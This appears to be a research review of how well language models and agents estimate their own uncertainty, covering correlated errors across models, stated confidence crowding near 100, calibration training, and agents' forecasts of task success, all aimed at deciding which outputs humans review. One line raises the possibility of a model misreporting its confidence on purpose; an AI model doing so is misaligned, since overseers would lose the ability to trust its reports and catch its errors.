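Gorbett and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.25 between the text answers of 15 open models that judged whether claims were true. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found 0.46 for 15 commercial and open models on a mix of benchmarks. Fifteen models with a correlation of 0.46 provide about as much information as two independent models, according to the design-effect formula for clustered cases.

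Choosing models from different providers helps only a little. In Chen's test, the correlation was 0.53 for models from the same provider and 0.46 for models from different ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models make more similar errors, so errors may become more alike as models improve.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found even higher correlations in forecasting. On 568 questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people. However, some of this correlation is unavoidable because outcomes depend partly on chance, so even forecasters who all gave the correct probabilities would have identical errors.

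When a question has more than two possible answers, two models can both be wrong and still disagree, which would trigger deferral. But models often choose the same wrong answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%, even though 98.4% of questions were answered correctly by at least one model. Ding found that when GPT-4.1 and one of three Claude models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 50% to 71% of the time, about twice the rate expected by chance.

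Code may be an exception. *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* found that a single model often repeated the same faulty program, but other models usually did not share its faults. A program can be wrong in many more ways than a multiple-choice answer, so two models are less likely to make the same mistake by chance.

Pairwise correlations can also understate how often all the models in a large panel fail together. Chen gave 67 models 330 mathematics problems, and all of them failed on 17 (5.2%, with a 95% interval of 3.0% to 8.1%). A standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted only 2.1%. No vote or choice among the models' answers could have been right on those 17, but a deferral rule could still have caught the ones on which the models gave different wrong answers.

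Gorbett and colleagues describe a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. The operator asks both models about a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both claims, they share an error. In some tests, up to 37% of the claims that two models jointly accepted were false, and this check could prove that at least 11% were. It cannot detect a shared error when both models accept the false claim and reject the true one.

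### When sampling is worth its cost

Sampling k answers takes k model calls for every question, including the easy ones. Pishehvar and colleagues calculate how this affects cost when a small model passes difficult questions to a larger one. If r is the share of questions passed on, this costs less than always using the large model only if one large-model call costs more than k/(1 − r) small-model calls. With ten samples and 56% of questions passed on, a large-model call would have to cost about 23 times as much as a small-model call, but theirs cost only about 12 times as much, judging by the large model's size. With five samples, the required ratio falls to about 11.

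Human review usually costs far more than 23 model calls, so sampling is cheap compared with reviewing every answer. It is harder to justify over a signal that needs no extra calls. Suppose a call costs 1 cent and an error costs $20. Nine extra calls cost 9 cents per question, so to pay for itself, sampling must catch at least one more error in every 222 questions than the other signal does with the same number of reviews. If the model reasons at length and each call costs 50 cents, sampling must catch one more in about every four questions, which is impossible if the model is wrong less often than that.

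A few samples often give most of the benefit. In tests by Pishehvar and colleagues, the AUROC was 0.79 with three samples, 0.87 with five and 0.86 with ten. Del and colleagues found that two samples combined with the model's stated confidence ranked errors better than eight samples of either signal alone. In mathematics, the AUROC was 0.84 for the combination, 0.79 for the majority share and 0.81 for stated confidence. An operator can stop sampling once the answers clearly agree. Ding calculated that such a rule would have used 60% fewer samples than always drawing 50, with the same error rate for the majority answer.

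Sampling is most useful for problems with a short final answer that the model can reach in several ways, such as calculations. For these problems, the extra calls also improve accuracy, because the majority answer is right more often than a single attempt. For questions of fact, a document search or a second model that makes different errors is probably a better use of the money. In either case, the operator should include unanimous answers in the random audits, because sampling the same model again can't establish how many of them are wrong.

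## Confidence that language models state in words or numbers

Stated confidence takes less computation than sampling, because the model gives it in the same reply as the answer or in one further reply. It also works with commercial models whose providers withhold token probabilities. *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) uses a typical prompt, in which the model must give an answer and then a whole number from 0 ("no confidence") to 100 ("absolute certainty"). A prompt can also require a probability for every option, or an interval that should contain the true number 90% of the time.

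Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, tried several more elaborate prompts. One was for five guesses with a confidence for each, and another was for a confidence at each step of the reasoning. A third prompt added a second pass, in which a model checked the first pass's reasoning for flaws before stating a confidence. In their example, a model stated 75% confidence in a wrong date for an artist's commission. The second pass flagged the date as based on guesses about the artist's life and lowered the confidence to 20%.

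Operators can also have a second model judge confidence from hedges in the answer, such as "probably" or "might", instead of using numbers. Tao and colleagues compared this method with numerical confidence and token probabilities in 80 models, and it gave the best calibration and ranking overall. For small models, some of the good ranking arose because their replies often didn't follow the instructions. The second model scored such replies as uncertain, and many of them were wrong. A simple format check would have caught them with less computation.

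The form of the question can greatly change how overconfident a model appears. Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, gave the small model Qwen3-4B short puzzles, such as one about a pencil in one of three boxes. In 300 of them, the clues left the answer open. The model expressed false certainty in 14% of these when it completed a sentence in words, in 27% when it could reply "I don't know", and in 80% when it scored its confidence from 1 to 5. The 80% may overstate the model's false certainty, because the prompt asked how confident it was about the answer, and a model could give a high score because it was certain that the clues don't settle the puzzle.

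Asking a model for its confidence can change its answer. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that asking for confidence made older models' judgments less accurate, while the accuracy of newer flagship models stayed the same or improved. An operator should therefore measure accuracy with the confidence question in the prompt.

### Crowding near the top of the scale

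Language models use few of the numbers on a 0-to-100 confidence scale. Dai and Wang tested six models on about 3,100 questions about general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions. Each model's three most common confidence values made up 78% to 92% of the values it gave, and no model used more than 28 of the 101 available numbers. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated a confidence of exactly 100 for 68% of the questions and answered 79% of those correctly.

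This limits what any threshold can do. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strictest threshold that accepts any answers accepts all those at 100, and about a fifth of those are wrong. An operator with enough staff to review half the answers could send the 32% below 100 to review, but would have to pick the other 18% at random from those at 100. If every answer had the same value, the operator would have to pick the entire half at random, as with signal Y.

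Dai and Wang nevertheless report AUROCs of 0.74 to 0.88, including 0.79 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The 0.79 is hard to reconcile with their other figures for the model, whose overall accuracy was 78%, almost the same as its accuracy when it stated a confidence of 100. The AUROC could not exceed 0.57 in a single set of questions with these properties, so averaging over the three tests may have distorted some of the figures.

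Every model's stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better on a scale of 0 to 20 than on a scale of 0 to 100. Raising the bottom of the scale to 60 did not help, because the models still gave scores near the top.

### Recent tests of stated confidence

All these tests presume a model that is not misreporting its confidence on purpose.

The confidence that models state tends to change too little with the difficulty of the questions. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, a preregistered study from May 2026. Confidence averaged 88% and accuracy 79%, but the models were overconfident on hard sets and mostly underconfident on easy ones.

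One set, LifeEval, lets the researchers control difficulty. The model is given a person's sex and minimum age, guesses the age at death, and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables give the actual probability. The models stated 34% on average for the 1-year margin, where the actual probability was 10%, and 81% for the 20-year margin, where it was 92%. The stated probability therefore rose little more than half as much as the actual one. An operator who checks a threshold on easy cases could accept the model's answers on far too many hard ones.

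On LifeEval, the correlation between stated confidence and the actual probability averaged 0.94 for the five reasoning models and 0.48 for the other six. However, the prompt includes the margin, which largely determines the difficulty, and few real cases come with that information. The correlation with outcomes would be lower, since even knowing the exact probability doesn't reveal which individuals will die early.

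#### The data-room audit

In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) tested six models from different companies on work closer to an analyst's. The models searched a folder of invented finance and insurance documents to answer 41 questions, with three runs per question. In one condition the folder held only the relevant documents, and in the other it also held many others.

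When given only the relevant documents, GPT-5.6-sol stated a confidence of at least 90 for all 123 answers. Its confidence averaged 98.5, but 83% of the answers were right. Fable 5's answers at 90 or above had an average confidence of 94.5, and 95% of them were right. The table shows results from the harder condition.

| Model | Accuracy, all answers | Share of answers stated at 90 or above | Mean confidence of those | Accuracy of those |
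|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 79% | 96% | 98 | 81% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 67% | 84% | 99 | 80% |
| Muse-Spark 1.2 | 74% | 82% | 97 | 78% |
| GLM-5.3 | 80% | 69% | 93 | 92% |
| Fable 5 | 78% | 66% | 94 | 89% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 74% | 62% | 94 | 93% |

Suppose one error is as bad as ten reviews, which makes the confidence threshold for acting on an answer 0.90. GPT-5.6-sol would act on 118 answers, 22 of them wrong, and defer five, for a total loss equivalent to 225 reviews. Reviewing everything would take 123 reviews. Qwen3.8-Max is less accurate overall, but it would act on 76 answers, five of them wrong, and defer 47, for a loss equivalent to 97 reviews. Using the model's confidence to decide when to defer would therefore be better than reviewing everything for Qwen3.8-Max, but worse for GPT-5.6-sol.

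The audit is too small to rank the models, and Sánchez declines to do so. Its grading is also open to doubt. The grader searched each reply for the expected answer and rejected some correct answers written in other forms, such as "$8.4M" for "$8.4 million". A later check found two defective questions and a third graded on a requirement it never stated. All the correct scores on that third question came from three companies' models, which happened to include the required detail.

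In the harder condition, 72% of the wrong answers had a stated confidence of 80 or more under the original grading, and about 50% did under a provisional regrading. GPT-5.6-sol's overconfidence doesn't depend on the two defective questions. They can account for at most six of its 21 errors in the easier condition, and without them its accuracy there would be no higher than 87%. Other grading mistakes could further narrow the gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy.

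#### Better and worse results on other tasks

Some models do well on *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026). It has 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions on spatial reasoning, calculation, exact words in well-known books, and facts that a model can't know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best (lowest) Brier scores among 15 models, both 0.103. A person with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Random guesses with a stated confidence of 25% would score 0.1875, and five models did worse, including Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at 0.367.

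Claude Opus 4.6 used the whole scale and was somewhat underconfident on all four kinds of question. But ranking answers is easier on this test than in most real work. A model that recognizes the unknowable questions can give them all 25%, which spreads out its confidence scores without requiring it to judge any difficult answer. This may partly explain why Gemini 3.1 Pro scored well here even though its confidence scores clustered at 100 elsewhere.

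*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, October 2026) found almost no useful information in models' stated confidence. Lee showed six models three students' answers to an exam question about happiness and asked which student, aged 17, 28 or 45, had written each. Lee then correlated each model's confidence with the correctness of its answers. Only Fable 5 had a statistically significant positive correlation, and it was weak (0.12). The correlations for GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 were near zero. Those for Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and GPT-4o were negative, between −0.14 and −0.27, so sending these models' least confident answers to a person would have been worse than sending answers chosen at random.

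The study ran 1,081 sessions, but all used the same three texts, which Lee chose because their style is misleading. For example, the 17-year-old's answer was the most formal. If a model is most confident about the text it misjudges, the correlation will be negative however often the researcher repeats the question. The result therefore shows that stated confidence can fail completely on one kind of judgment, but it provides little evidence of how common such failures are.

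GPT-5.6 Sol's calibration differs so widely by task that an operator can't apply a correction from one task to another. When Lee presented the texts without any background, the model's stated confidence averaged 64% and it was right 63% of the time, so it was well calibrated overall, but its confidence didn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. In the data room it was overconfident by about 16 points, and on the open conjectures the related Sol Ultra model was overconfident by about 50 points.

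Findings are also mixed on whether reasoning improves calibration. Michael and colleagues found reasoning models better calibrated than others on LifeEval, and Tao and colleagues found that reasoning cut the share of highly overconfident answers by more than 20%. In ConfidenceBench, GPT-5 had a better Brier score at standard or high reasoning effort (0.117 and 0.121) than at low effort (0.141). But Mei and colleagues found that four reasoning models from late 2024 and early 2025 became more overconfident as they reasoned longer, especially on questions they got wrong.

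These findings are partly compatible. Longer reasoning corrects some mistakes, and the remaining mistakes are ones the model found a convincing argument for, so confidence in wrong answers can rise even while overall calibration improves. The tasks also differ in how much reasoning can help, since it can check a calculation but can't supply a missing fact. The second pass that looks for flaws improved calibration for o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 but worsened it for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

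### Stated intervals as a test of spread

When a language model states an interval, a tester can check it for underdispersion (too narrow a spread) without drawing samples. The FermiEval benchmark, from *LLMs are Overconfident*, does this with 500 test questions that call for rough estimates, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania. The answers are powers of ten. For three small commercial models, the 99% intervals contained the true answer about 65% of the time on average.

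Asking GPT-4o mini for more certainty hardly changed how often its intervals contained the true value. They contained it in 63% of cases when the prompt asked for 90%, in 59% when it asked for 95%, and in 64% when it asked for 99%. If errors follow a normal distribution, a 99% interval should be 57% wider than a 90% one. On the same assumption, GPT-4o mini's errors were 1.8 times as large as its 90% intervals implied and 2.8 times as large as its 99% intervals implied, so widening the intervals by a single factor cannot correct both.

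The paper explains the pattern with a "perception tunnel". In each reply, the model behaves as if it had access to only part of its own distribution, containing a share β of the probability. An interval meant to contain 99% of the probability then contains 0.99 × β, so coverage cannot exceed β. With β at 0.65, the predicted coverage is 59%, 62% and 64% for the three levels, fairly close to what GPT-4o mini achieved. This explanation describes the behaviour well but does not establish what happens inside the model.

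GPT-4o mini's token probabilities contained some of the uncertainty that its stated intervals left out. When the researchers built intervals from the probabilities the model gave to each possible power of ten, coverage rose to 85%, 89% and 90%. The models are old, but even the best model in QuantSightBench stated intervals that were too narrow.

### Proposed causes of overconfidence

The hard-easy pattern has a statistical explanation. If confidence is a noisy guide to accuracy, it falls less than accuracy does as questions get harder. Michael and colleagues note that people show the same pattern. Noise accounts for overconfidence on hard questions, but not for a model that gives a confidence of 98 on nearly every question.

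Another proposed cause is training with rewards. If raters prefer answers that sound sure, training on their ratings will reward sounding sure. Rewarding only correct answers doesn't solve this, because the model's stated confidence then has no effect on the reward. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, by Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), reports that such training on mathematics left the ECE almost unchanged on mathematics and raised it from 0.47 to 0.52 on other questions. But in the Qwen3 models that Tao and colleagues tested, post-training improved both stated confidence and token probabilities.

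Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the cause of overconfidence inside two models with about 3 billion parameters each. They took questions that a model had answered wrongly, replaced the wrong answer with the right one in the conversation, and asked for its confidence again. In some cases, the model stated much higher confidence in the wrong answer than in the right one. The researchers used these cases to trace which parts of the network contributed to high confidence numbers, and found most of them in the middle and late layers. Cutting fewer than 0.6% of the possible connections removed about three quarters of the preference for high numbers over low ones.

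Intervening on ten of these components lowered one Llama model's ECE on factual questions from 0.57 to 0.02. A milder intervention left a higher ECE of 0.06 but gave a better Brier score, 0.146 against 0.161. This suggests that the stronger intervention made the confidence more uniform and less able to rank answers by how likely they are to be correct, which would make it a worse signal for choosing which answers to review when humans can review only some of them.

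Mazzaccara and colleagues describe the mechanism differently. In Qwen3-4B, certainty was the default and came from many shared features of the network, while a small group of features produced expressions of doubt. Strengthening 20 of these features corrected 32 of the 34 errors in the sentence-completion test but only one of the 241 errors with numerical scores. A model may have a usable internal sign of doubt that affects its words but not its numerical scores. Both studies used small models, so their findings may not hold for the largest ones.

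### Training for calibrated confidence

Developers can instead reward a model for stating the right probability. If z is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the stated confidence, a common reward is

reward = z − (c − z)².

If an answer has probability p of being right and the stated confidence is c, the expected reward is 2pc − c², which is highest when c equals p. When p is 0.60, the expected reward is 0.36 for stating 0.60 and 0.24 for stating 0.95.

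Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, trained a model with this reward on factual questions. The ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049, and accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%. The share of wrong answers given with confidence above 0.7 fell from 89% to 4%. The Brier score fell from 0.504 to 0.166. Stating 36% for every answer would have scored 0.23, so the trained model's confidence also helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

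Guo and colleagues also trained a version that writes a marker during its reasoning when it is unsure of a fact. Across six sets of factual questions, the share of wrong answers that had a marker rose from 38% to 59%. The marker could trigger deferral before the model has finished, but by itself it would have missed 41% of the errors.

Crowding makes this training less effective. Wang, Luo and colleagues prove that training pushes a model toward or away from a confidence value in proportion to how often the model states that value, so a model that almost never states 40% gets almost no feedback about it. When they trained Qwen3-8B with the reward above, its ECE fell but its AUROC did not rise. The trained model's accuracy was 39 points lower on a harder mathematics test than on an easier one, but its mean confidence was only 10 points lower.

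Their remedy is a preparatory training stage called CalibSFT. The base model answers each question 50 times. Each answer then gets a target confidence halfway between the share of correct answers to that question and its own score, which is 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. The training set contains the same number of examples for each target value, so the model trains on the whole scale. It learns to state low confidence after wrong answers without learning to imitate their reasoning. The training covered mathematics, and the table gives average results on eight mathematics benchmarks and eight others.

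| Training of Qwen3-8B | ECE, mathematics | AUROC, mathematics | ECE, other subjects | AUROC, other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.34 | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| Reward for correct answers only | 0.32 | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| Reward for calibrated confidence | 0.14 | 0.82 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| CalibSFT only | 0.14 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.61 |
| CalibSFT, then reward for calibrated confidence | 0.09 | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.71 |

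The combination did best throughout, but much of the benefit was limited to mathematics. On other subjects, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was still 18 points, and CalibSFT alone produced a worse ranking than no training.

Training also changes which scale works best. After CalibSFT and the calibration reward, a scale in steps of 1% gave a lower ECE on mathematics (0.09) than steps of 5% (0.12) or the words "low", "medium" and "high" (0.16). Dai and Wang found an advantage for a coarser scale in models that had no such training and used few of the finer values.

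## Agents that act over many steps

An AI agent chooses an action, such as searching the web or editing a file, reads the result and then chooses the next action, often dozens of times in one run. The uncertainty signal therefore has to predict whether the whole run will succeed, not just whether one answer is right.

Errors compound because each action depends on the results of earlier ones. An agent that picks the wrong customer account in step 2 may carry out every later step correctly on that account. High confidence in those later steps would be justified, even though the run has already failed.

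Tools add uncertainty that the model cannot measure. If a search returns an outdated price, ten sampled answers based on it will probably all repeat the mistake. Lin and colleagues point out that a tool call with a wrong but plausible input can still return a result that looks valid. Calibrating the model won't reveal such errors, but repeating the query or checking a second source may.

An agent can also be uncertain because a request is vague, and the user can resolve that uncertainty. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) tested a prompt that tells the agent to rate, at each step, its confidence in the action and how unclear the request is. If the second rating reaches 0.5, the agent must ask the user for details. Matsnev made half of the tasks vague by removing details. On simulated household tasks, GPT-5.1 asked for details on 48% of the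 vague requests, compared with 26% when the prompt called for a single confidence score. On shopping tasks, it asked on only one in ten vague requests with either prompt.

Deferral also has to happen early enough for a person to intervene. A person can stop an email before the agent sends it but not afterwards, so an uncertainty estimate that becomes reliable only at the end of a run may come too late.

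### Calibrated steps and calibrated runs

Suppose a run has ten steps, each with a 95% chance of success, and any failed step ruins the run. An agent that states 95% confidence at every step is perfectly calibrated on individual steps, but the chance that the whole run succeeds still depends on how the failures are related.

| Relation between the steps | Chance that all ten succeed |
|---|---|
| All fail together or not at all | 95% |
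| Independent | 0.95¹⁰ = 60% |
| At most one step fails in any run | 1 − 10 × 0.05 = 50% |

The step confidences are the same in all three cases, so no formula based only on them can be right for all three. Multiplying them gives the correct chance that every step succeeds if each one is the chance that a step succeeds given that all earlier steps did. A confidence that is calibrated over all runs may not equal that chance. If the agent can repair a failed step, even the correct product can understate its chance of finishing the task.

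Lin and colleagues measured the effect in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. They counted a step as right if it did not take the agent further from the goal. When they multiplied the average success rates of the first 20 steps, they got a predicted 49% of runs with no wrong step, but the actual share was 62%. Over 50 steps, the prediction was 14% and the actual share was 27%. The predictions were too low because wrong steps tended to occur in the same runs.

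Overconfidence has the opposite effect, which can be much larger. If an agent states 95% confidence at each of ten independent steps but succeeds at only 90% of them, the product of its estimates is 60%, while the true chance of completing all ten is 35%. In another test by Lin and colleagues, a model answered chains of four unrelated questions. Its ECE was 0.16 to 0.20 for single questions but 0.36 to 0.53 for the product of its estimates over a chain.

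The alternative is to ask the agent directly for the probability that the run will succeed. This forecast has to be tested separately from the agent's confidence in single steps. In the ALFWorld runs, Qwen3.5-9B's confidence in single steps was too low at all 50 step numbers, while its forecasts for the run were far too high in the last ten steps. Forecasts for the run are easier to test than confidence in single steps, because the tester needs only the final outcome of each run.

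### Forecasts by coding agents

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) collected such forecasts in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*. They chose 100 tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro, a set of software problems whose solutions change 107 lines of code on average. Three models each attempted every task, and a second agent built on the same model estimated the chance of success. This agent could read the files but not run code. Before the work it saw only the task and the existing code, during the work it saw the attempt so far, and afterwards it saw the finished change. The table gives the mean forecast, with the AUROC in brackets.

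| Time of forecast | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work | 70% (0.62) | 99% (0.53) | 64% (0.64) |
| After 25% of the steps | 67% (0.53) | 87% (0.49) | 58% (0.62) |
| After 50% | 63% (0.51) | 80% (0.64) | 37% (0.52) |
| After 75% | 47% (0.53) | 67% (0.64) | 17% (0.52) |
| After the work | 73% (0.58) | 77% (0.51) | 61% (0.55) |
| After the work, asked to find bugs | 61% (0.55) | 62% (0.57) | 47% (0.64) |
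| Tasks actually solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |

All three models' forecasts, whether made before or after the work, were far too high and would have been of little use for choosing which changes a person should check. In ordinary reviews of finished work, 72% of failed attempts got a forecast of 0.7 or more, so a threshold of 0.7 would have accepted them.

The forecasts also ranked the attempts poorly. Because the models solved only 22 to 35 tasks each, the AUROCs have wide intervals, such as 0.50 to 0.75 for GPT-5.2-Codex before the work and 0.46 to 0.70 afterwards. For all three models, forecasts made before the work ranked attempts slightly better than ordinary reviews of the result, but no difference was statistically significant. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution distracts the reviewer from how hard the task is. In one task, the agent estimated a 45% chance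 of success beforehand because it might not find the exact name of a browser setting. It raised the estimate to 82% after seeing a tidy change that turned out to fail.

Forecasts fell as the work went on, but by about as much in successful attempts as in failed ones. The average forecasts for the two groups stayed within five points of each other throughout. Claude Opus 4.5's forecasts fell slightly more in successes (46 points) than in failures (38). This shared decline can improve calibration without making forecasts better at separating successes from failures. GPT-5.2-Codex's ECE fell from 0.32 to 0.19 between the first and last checkpoints because its forecasts came closer to the average success rate, while its AUROC stayed at 0.53. Deferring whenever a forecast fell below a fixed threshold would have sent more and more attempts to humans, with hardly any preference for the failing ones.

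Asking the reviewer to look for bugs before estimating the chance of success lowered the forecasts by 12 to 15 percentage points on average. The share of failed attempts with a forecast of at least 70% fell from 72% to 45%. In one failed attempt, a one-line change seemed to add a missing field, and an ordinary reviewer gave it an 85% chance of success. The bug-finding reviewer found that another function would still leave the field out, and gave it 25%.

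For GPT-5.2-Codex, however, the instruction lowered forecasts almost equally for good and bad changes (11 and 12 points), so simple rescaling could have achieved the same. Gemini 3 Pro's forecasts fell by 18 points for bad changes and 5 for good ones, and Claude Opus 4.5's fell by 16 and 8. This would make the forecasts better at ranking good changes above bad ones, but the study is too small to establish that. The bug search raised the cost per task from $0.23 to $0.52, which is still cheap compared with a human code review.

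Agreement among the three models did not mean their predictions were reliable. Before any work began, all three made the same prediction of success or failure for 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

#### Newer tests on terminal tasks

*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) tested newer models on tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands, such as configuring a server or repairing a program. Each model forecast its chance of success from the task description alone. On TBLite, a set of 100 tasks, the forecasts were too high by 13 percentage points for GLM-5.2, a leading open model, and by 22 and 38 points for the small models Tmax-9B and Qwen3.5-9B. On the harder Terminal-Bench 2.1, the gaps were 15, 24 and 41 points. The models' forecasts were lower for the harder tasks, but they fell by less than the success rates did.

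GLM-5.2's gap is smaller partly because it succeeded more often. It solved 73% of the TBLite tasks, so its forecasts could be at most 27 points too high on average, and the actual excess was about half that. GPT-5.2-Codex's forecasts before the work were 35 points too high out of a possible 65, which is also about half the maximum.

Forecasts for single tasks could be badly wrong. On a task about a login service, Qwen3.5-9B and GLM-5.2 both estimated their chance of success at 88%. Over 32 attempts each, GLM-5.2 succeeded 26 times and Qwen3.5-9B failed every time.

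Suvarna and colleagues also had the models score 32 finished attempts at each task, all by Qwen3.5-9B, and used the scores to pick the attempt most likely to be right. On TBLite, a random pick would have been right 42% of the time and a perfect judge 85%. Qwen3.5-9B's picks were right 54% of the time and GLM-5.2's 65%. The records of these attempts included error messages and test results, which the reviewers of finished code in the earlier study did not have. That may be one reason the scores were more informative here.

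### Confidence at checkpoints during a run

Lin and colleagues propose the trajectory-checkpoint expected calibration error (TC-ECE) to test forecasts made during a run. At every step, or at other fixed checkpoints, the agent states the probability that the run will succeed. The tester pairs each forecast with the run's final outcome and calculates the ECE over all the pairs. Forecasts from one run share an outcome, so confidence intervals require the cluster bootstrap.

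TC-ECE can hide errors that change during a run. Suppose an agent gives a 60% chance of success at 100 early checkpoints, where 75% of the runs go on to succeed, and at 50 late checkpoints, where 30% do. The success rate over all 150 checkpoints is 60%, so the TC-ECE is zero, even though the agent was underconfident early and overconfident late. Lin and colleagues therefore recommend also reporting, for each stage, the average forecast minus the success rate. They found the same drift in all four of their tests. Two used HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several searches, and two used ALFWorld.

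| Model and task | Success rate | TC-ECE | Early gap, points | Late gap, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | 66% | 0.125 | −10 | +29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, HotpotQA | 72% | 0.248 | +25 | +61 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | 51% | 0.209 | −12 | +42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | 32% | 0.650 | +30 | +83 |

The late gap for Gemini 3.1 Pro comes from only 13 checkpoints. In ALFWorld, easy tasks end early and hard ones continue to the 50-step limit. Qwen3.5-9B solved 97% of the easiest type of task, averaging 16 steps, but only 13.5% of the hardest type, averaging 46. Any forecast that ignores how long the run has lasted will therefore become too high as the run continues, even if the agent never grows more confident.

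Lin and colleagues compared the stated forecasts with a baseline that used only the number of steps so far. In ALFWorld, the step count had an AUROC of 0.755 for Qwen3.5-9B's runs, against 0.533 for the model's own forecasts. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 0.768 and 0.293, so its forecasts tended to be more confident in runs that failed. On HotpotQA, where most runs are short, the step count was almost useless. Gemini 3.1 Pro's forecasts ranked its runs clearly better than the step count did, while Qwen2.5-32B's were only slightly better (0.591 against 0.562), a difference that could be due to chance.

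Testers also have to switch off deferral while they collect the runs. Otherwise the selective-labels problem returns, because runs that the signal stopped have no late checkpoints.

In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied when during a run an agent's uncertainty estimates become useful. Five open models answered research questions by searching the web, with up to 80 tool calls per run, and stated their confidence at each step. At the end of a run, this stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, neither stated confidence nor any measure based on token probabilities exceeded 0.60, and after 90% of the run none reached 0.70. Combining five signals did no better than stated confidence alone.

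Their main explanation is that agents often abandon one line of search for another. In BrowseComp, a set of questions about hard-to-find facts, 87% of runs contained at least one such switch, and the average was 8.5. In one run, the agent was looking for a headmaster who later became an ambassador. Its confidence fell from 70% to 55% over four searches, but those figures described searches it later dropped. Its confidence rose to 95% once it combined the clues and found the right man.

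The difference between 0.85 here and 0.51 to 0.58 for ordinary reviews of finished code is probably due to the evidence available. A search agent that finds a page matching every clue has good reason to be confident, whereas the code reviewers could not run any tests. Li and colleagues recommend waiting until a run ends and restarting it if the final confidence is low, which worked better in their experiments than intervening midway. This suits research, where a failed run wastes only time and computation, but not an agent that has already sent payments.

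### Run length and other simple baselines

Some signals seem to predict failure well only because failing runs are longer. If an agent states a confidence of 0.95 at every step, the product of its confidences is 0.60 after 10 steps and 0.13 after 40. When failing runs last longer, this product tends to be lower for them than for successful runs, even though the agent's stated confidence never changes.

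Matsnev tested this by replacing GPT-5.1's stated confidences with random numbers. The table shows AUROCs for the prompt with a single confidence score on 100 tasks of each kind.

| Score for the run | Household tasks | Shopping | Other simulated websites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidences, multiplied | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| Random numbers, multiplied | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| 1 divided by the number of steps | 0.96 | 0.74 | 0.53 |

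On the household tasks, the stated confidences did not improve predictions of success beyond what the length of the run already provided. They may have helped a little on the shopping tasks, and none of the scores predicted success on the other websites. Matsnev's formula takes a root of the product to adjust for length, which should have removed most of the effect of length. But the random scores had an ECE of 0.565 when 57.5% of the runs succeeded, so they must have been close to zero, which is consistent with using the product without the root.

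In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to state at each step the probability that the run would succeed, and rewarded it according to the final outcome. On recorded runs from three simulated environments, training raised the AUROC from near 0.5 (chance) to between 0.68 and 0.85. A predictor that used only the step number and the length of the model's output reached 0.79 to 0.86, and beat the trained model in two of the three environments. After Hathidara removed the part of the trained model's confidence that these two features could explain, its AUROC was still 0.63 to 0.81, so its confidence contained information about success that the two features did not.

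As with single questions, a good AUROC can come from recognizing hard tasks. Hathidara therefore compared successful and failed attempts at the same task, at the same step. After training on live household tasks, the agent could recognize from its first step which tasks it was likely to fail, but it was much less able to tell a successful attempt from a failed one at the same task. Recognizing hard tasks is enough for deciding which ones to give to a person at the start, but stopping a run that has gone wrong requires telling good attempts from bad ones.

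A model's internal states may be more informative than the text it generates. Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026), in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, trained predictors on the internal states of three open models and report that these predictors forecast success better than signals from the generated text did.

Any of these signals should beat the following baselines, which cost almost nothing.

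| Baseline | What to compare |
|---|---|
| The average success rate as the forecast for every run | Brier score |
| The past success rate for the same type of task | AUROC and Brier score before the run starts |
| The number of steps so far and the length of the output | AUROC and Brier score during the run |
| Random numbers, combined by the same formula as the step confidences | AUROC |
| Random deferral of the same number of cases | Success rate of the whole system |

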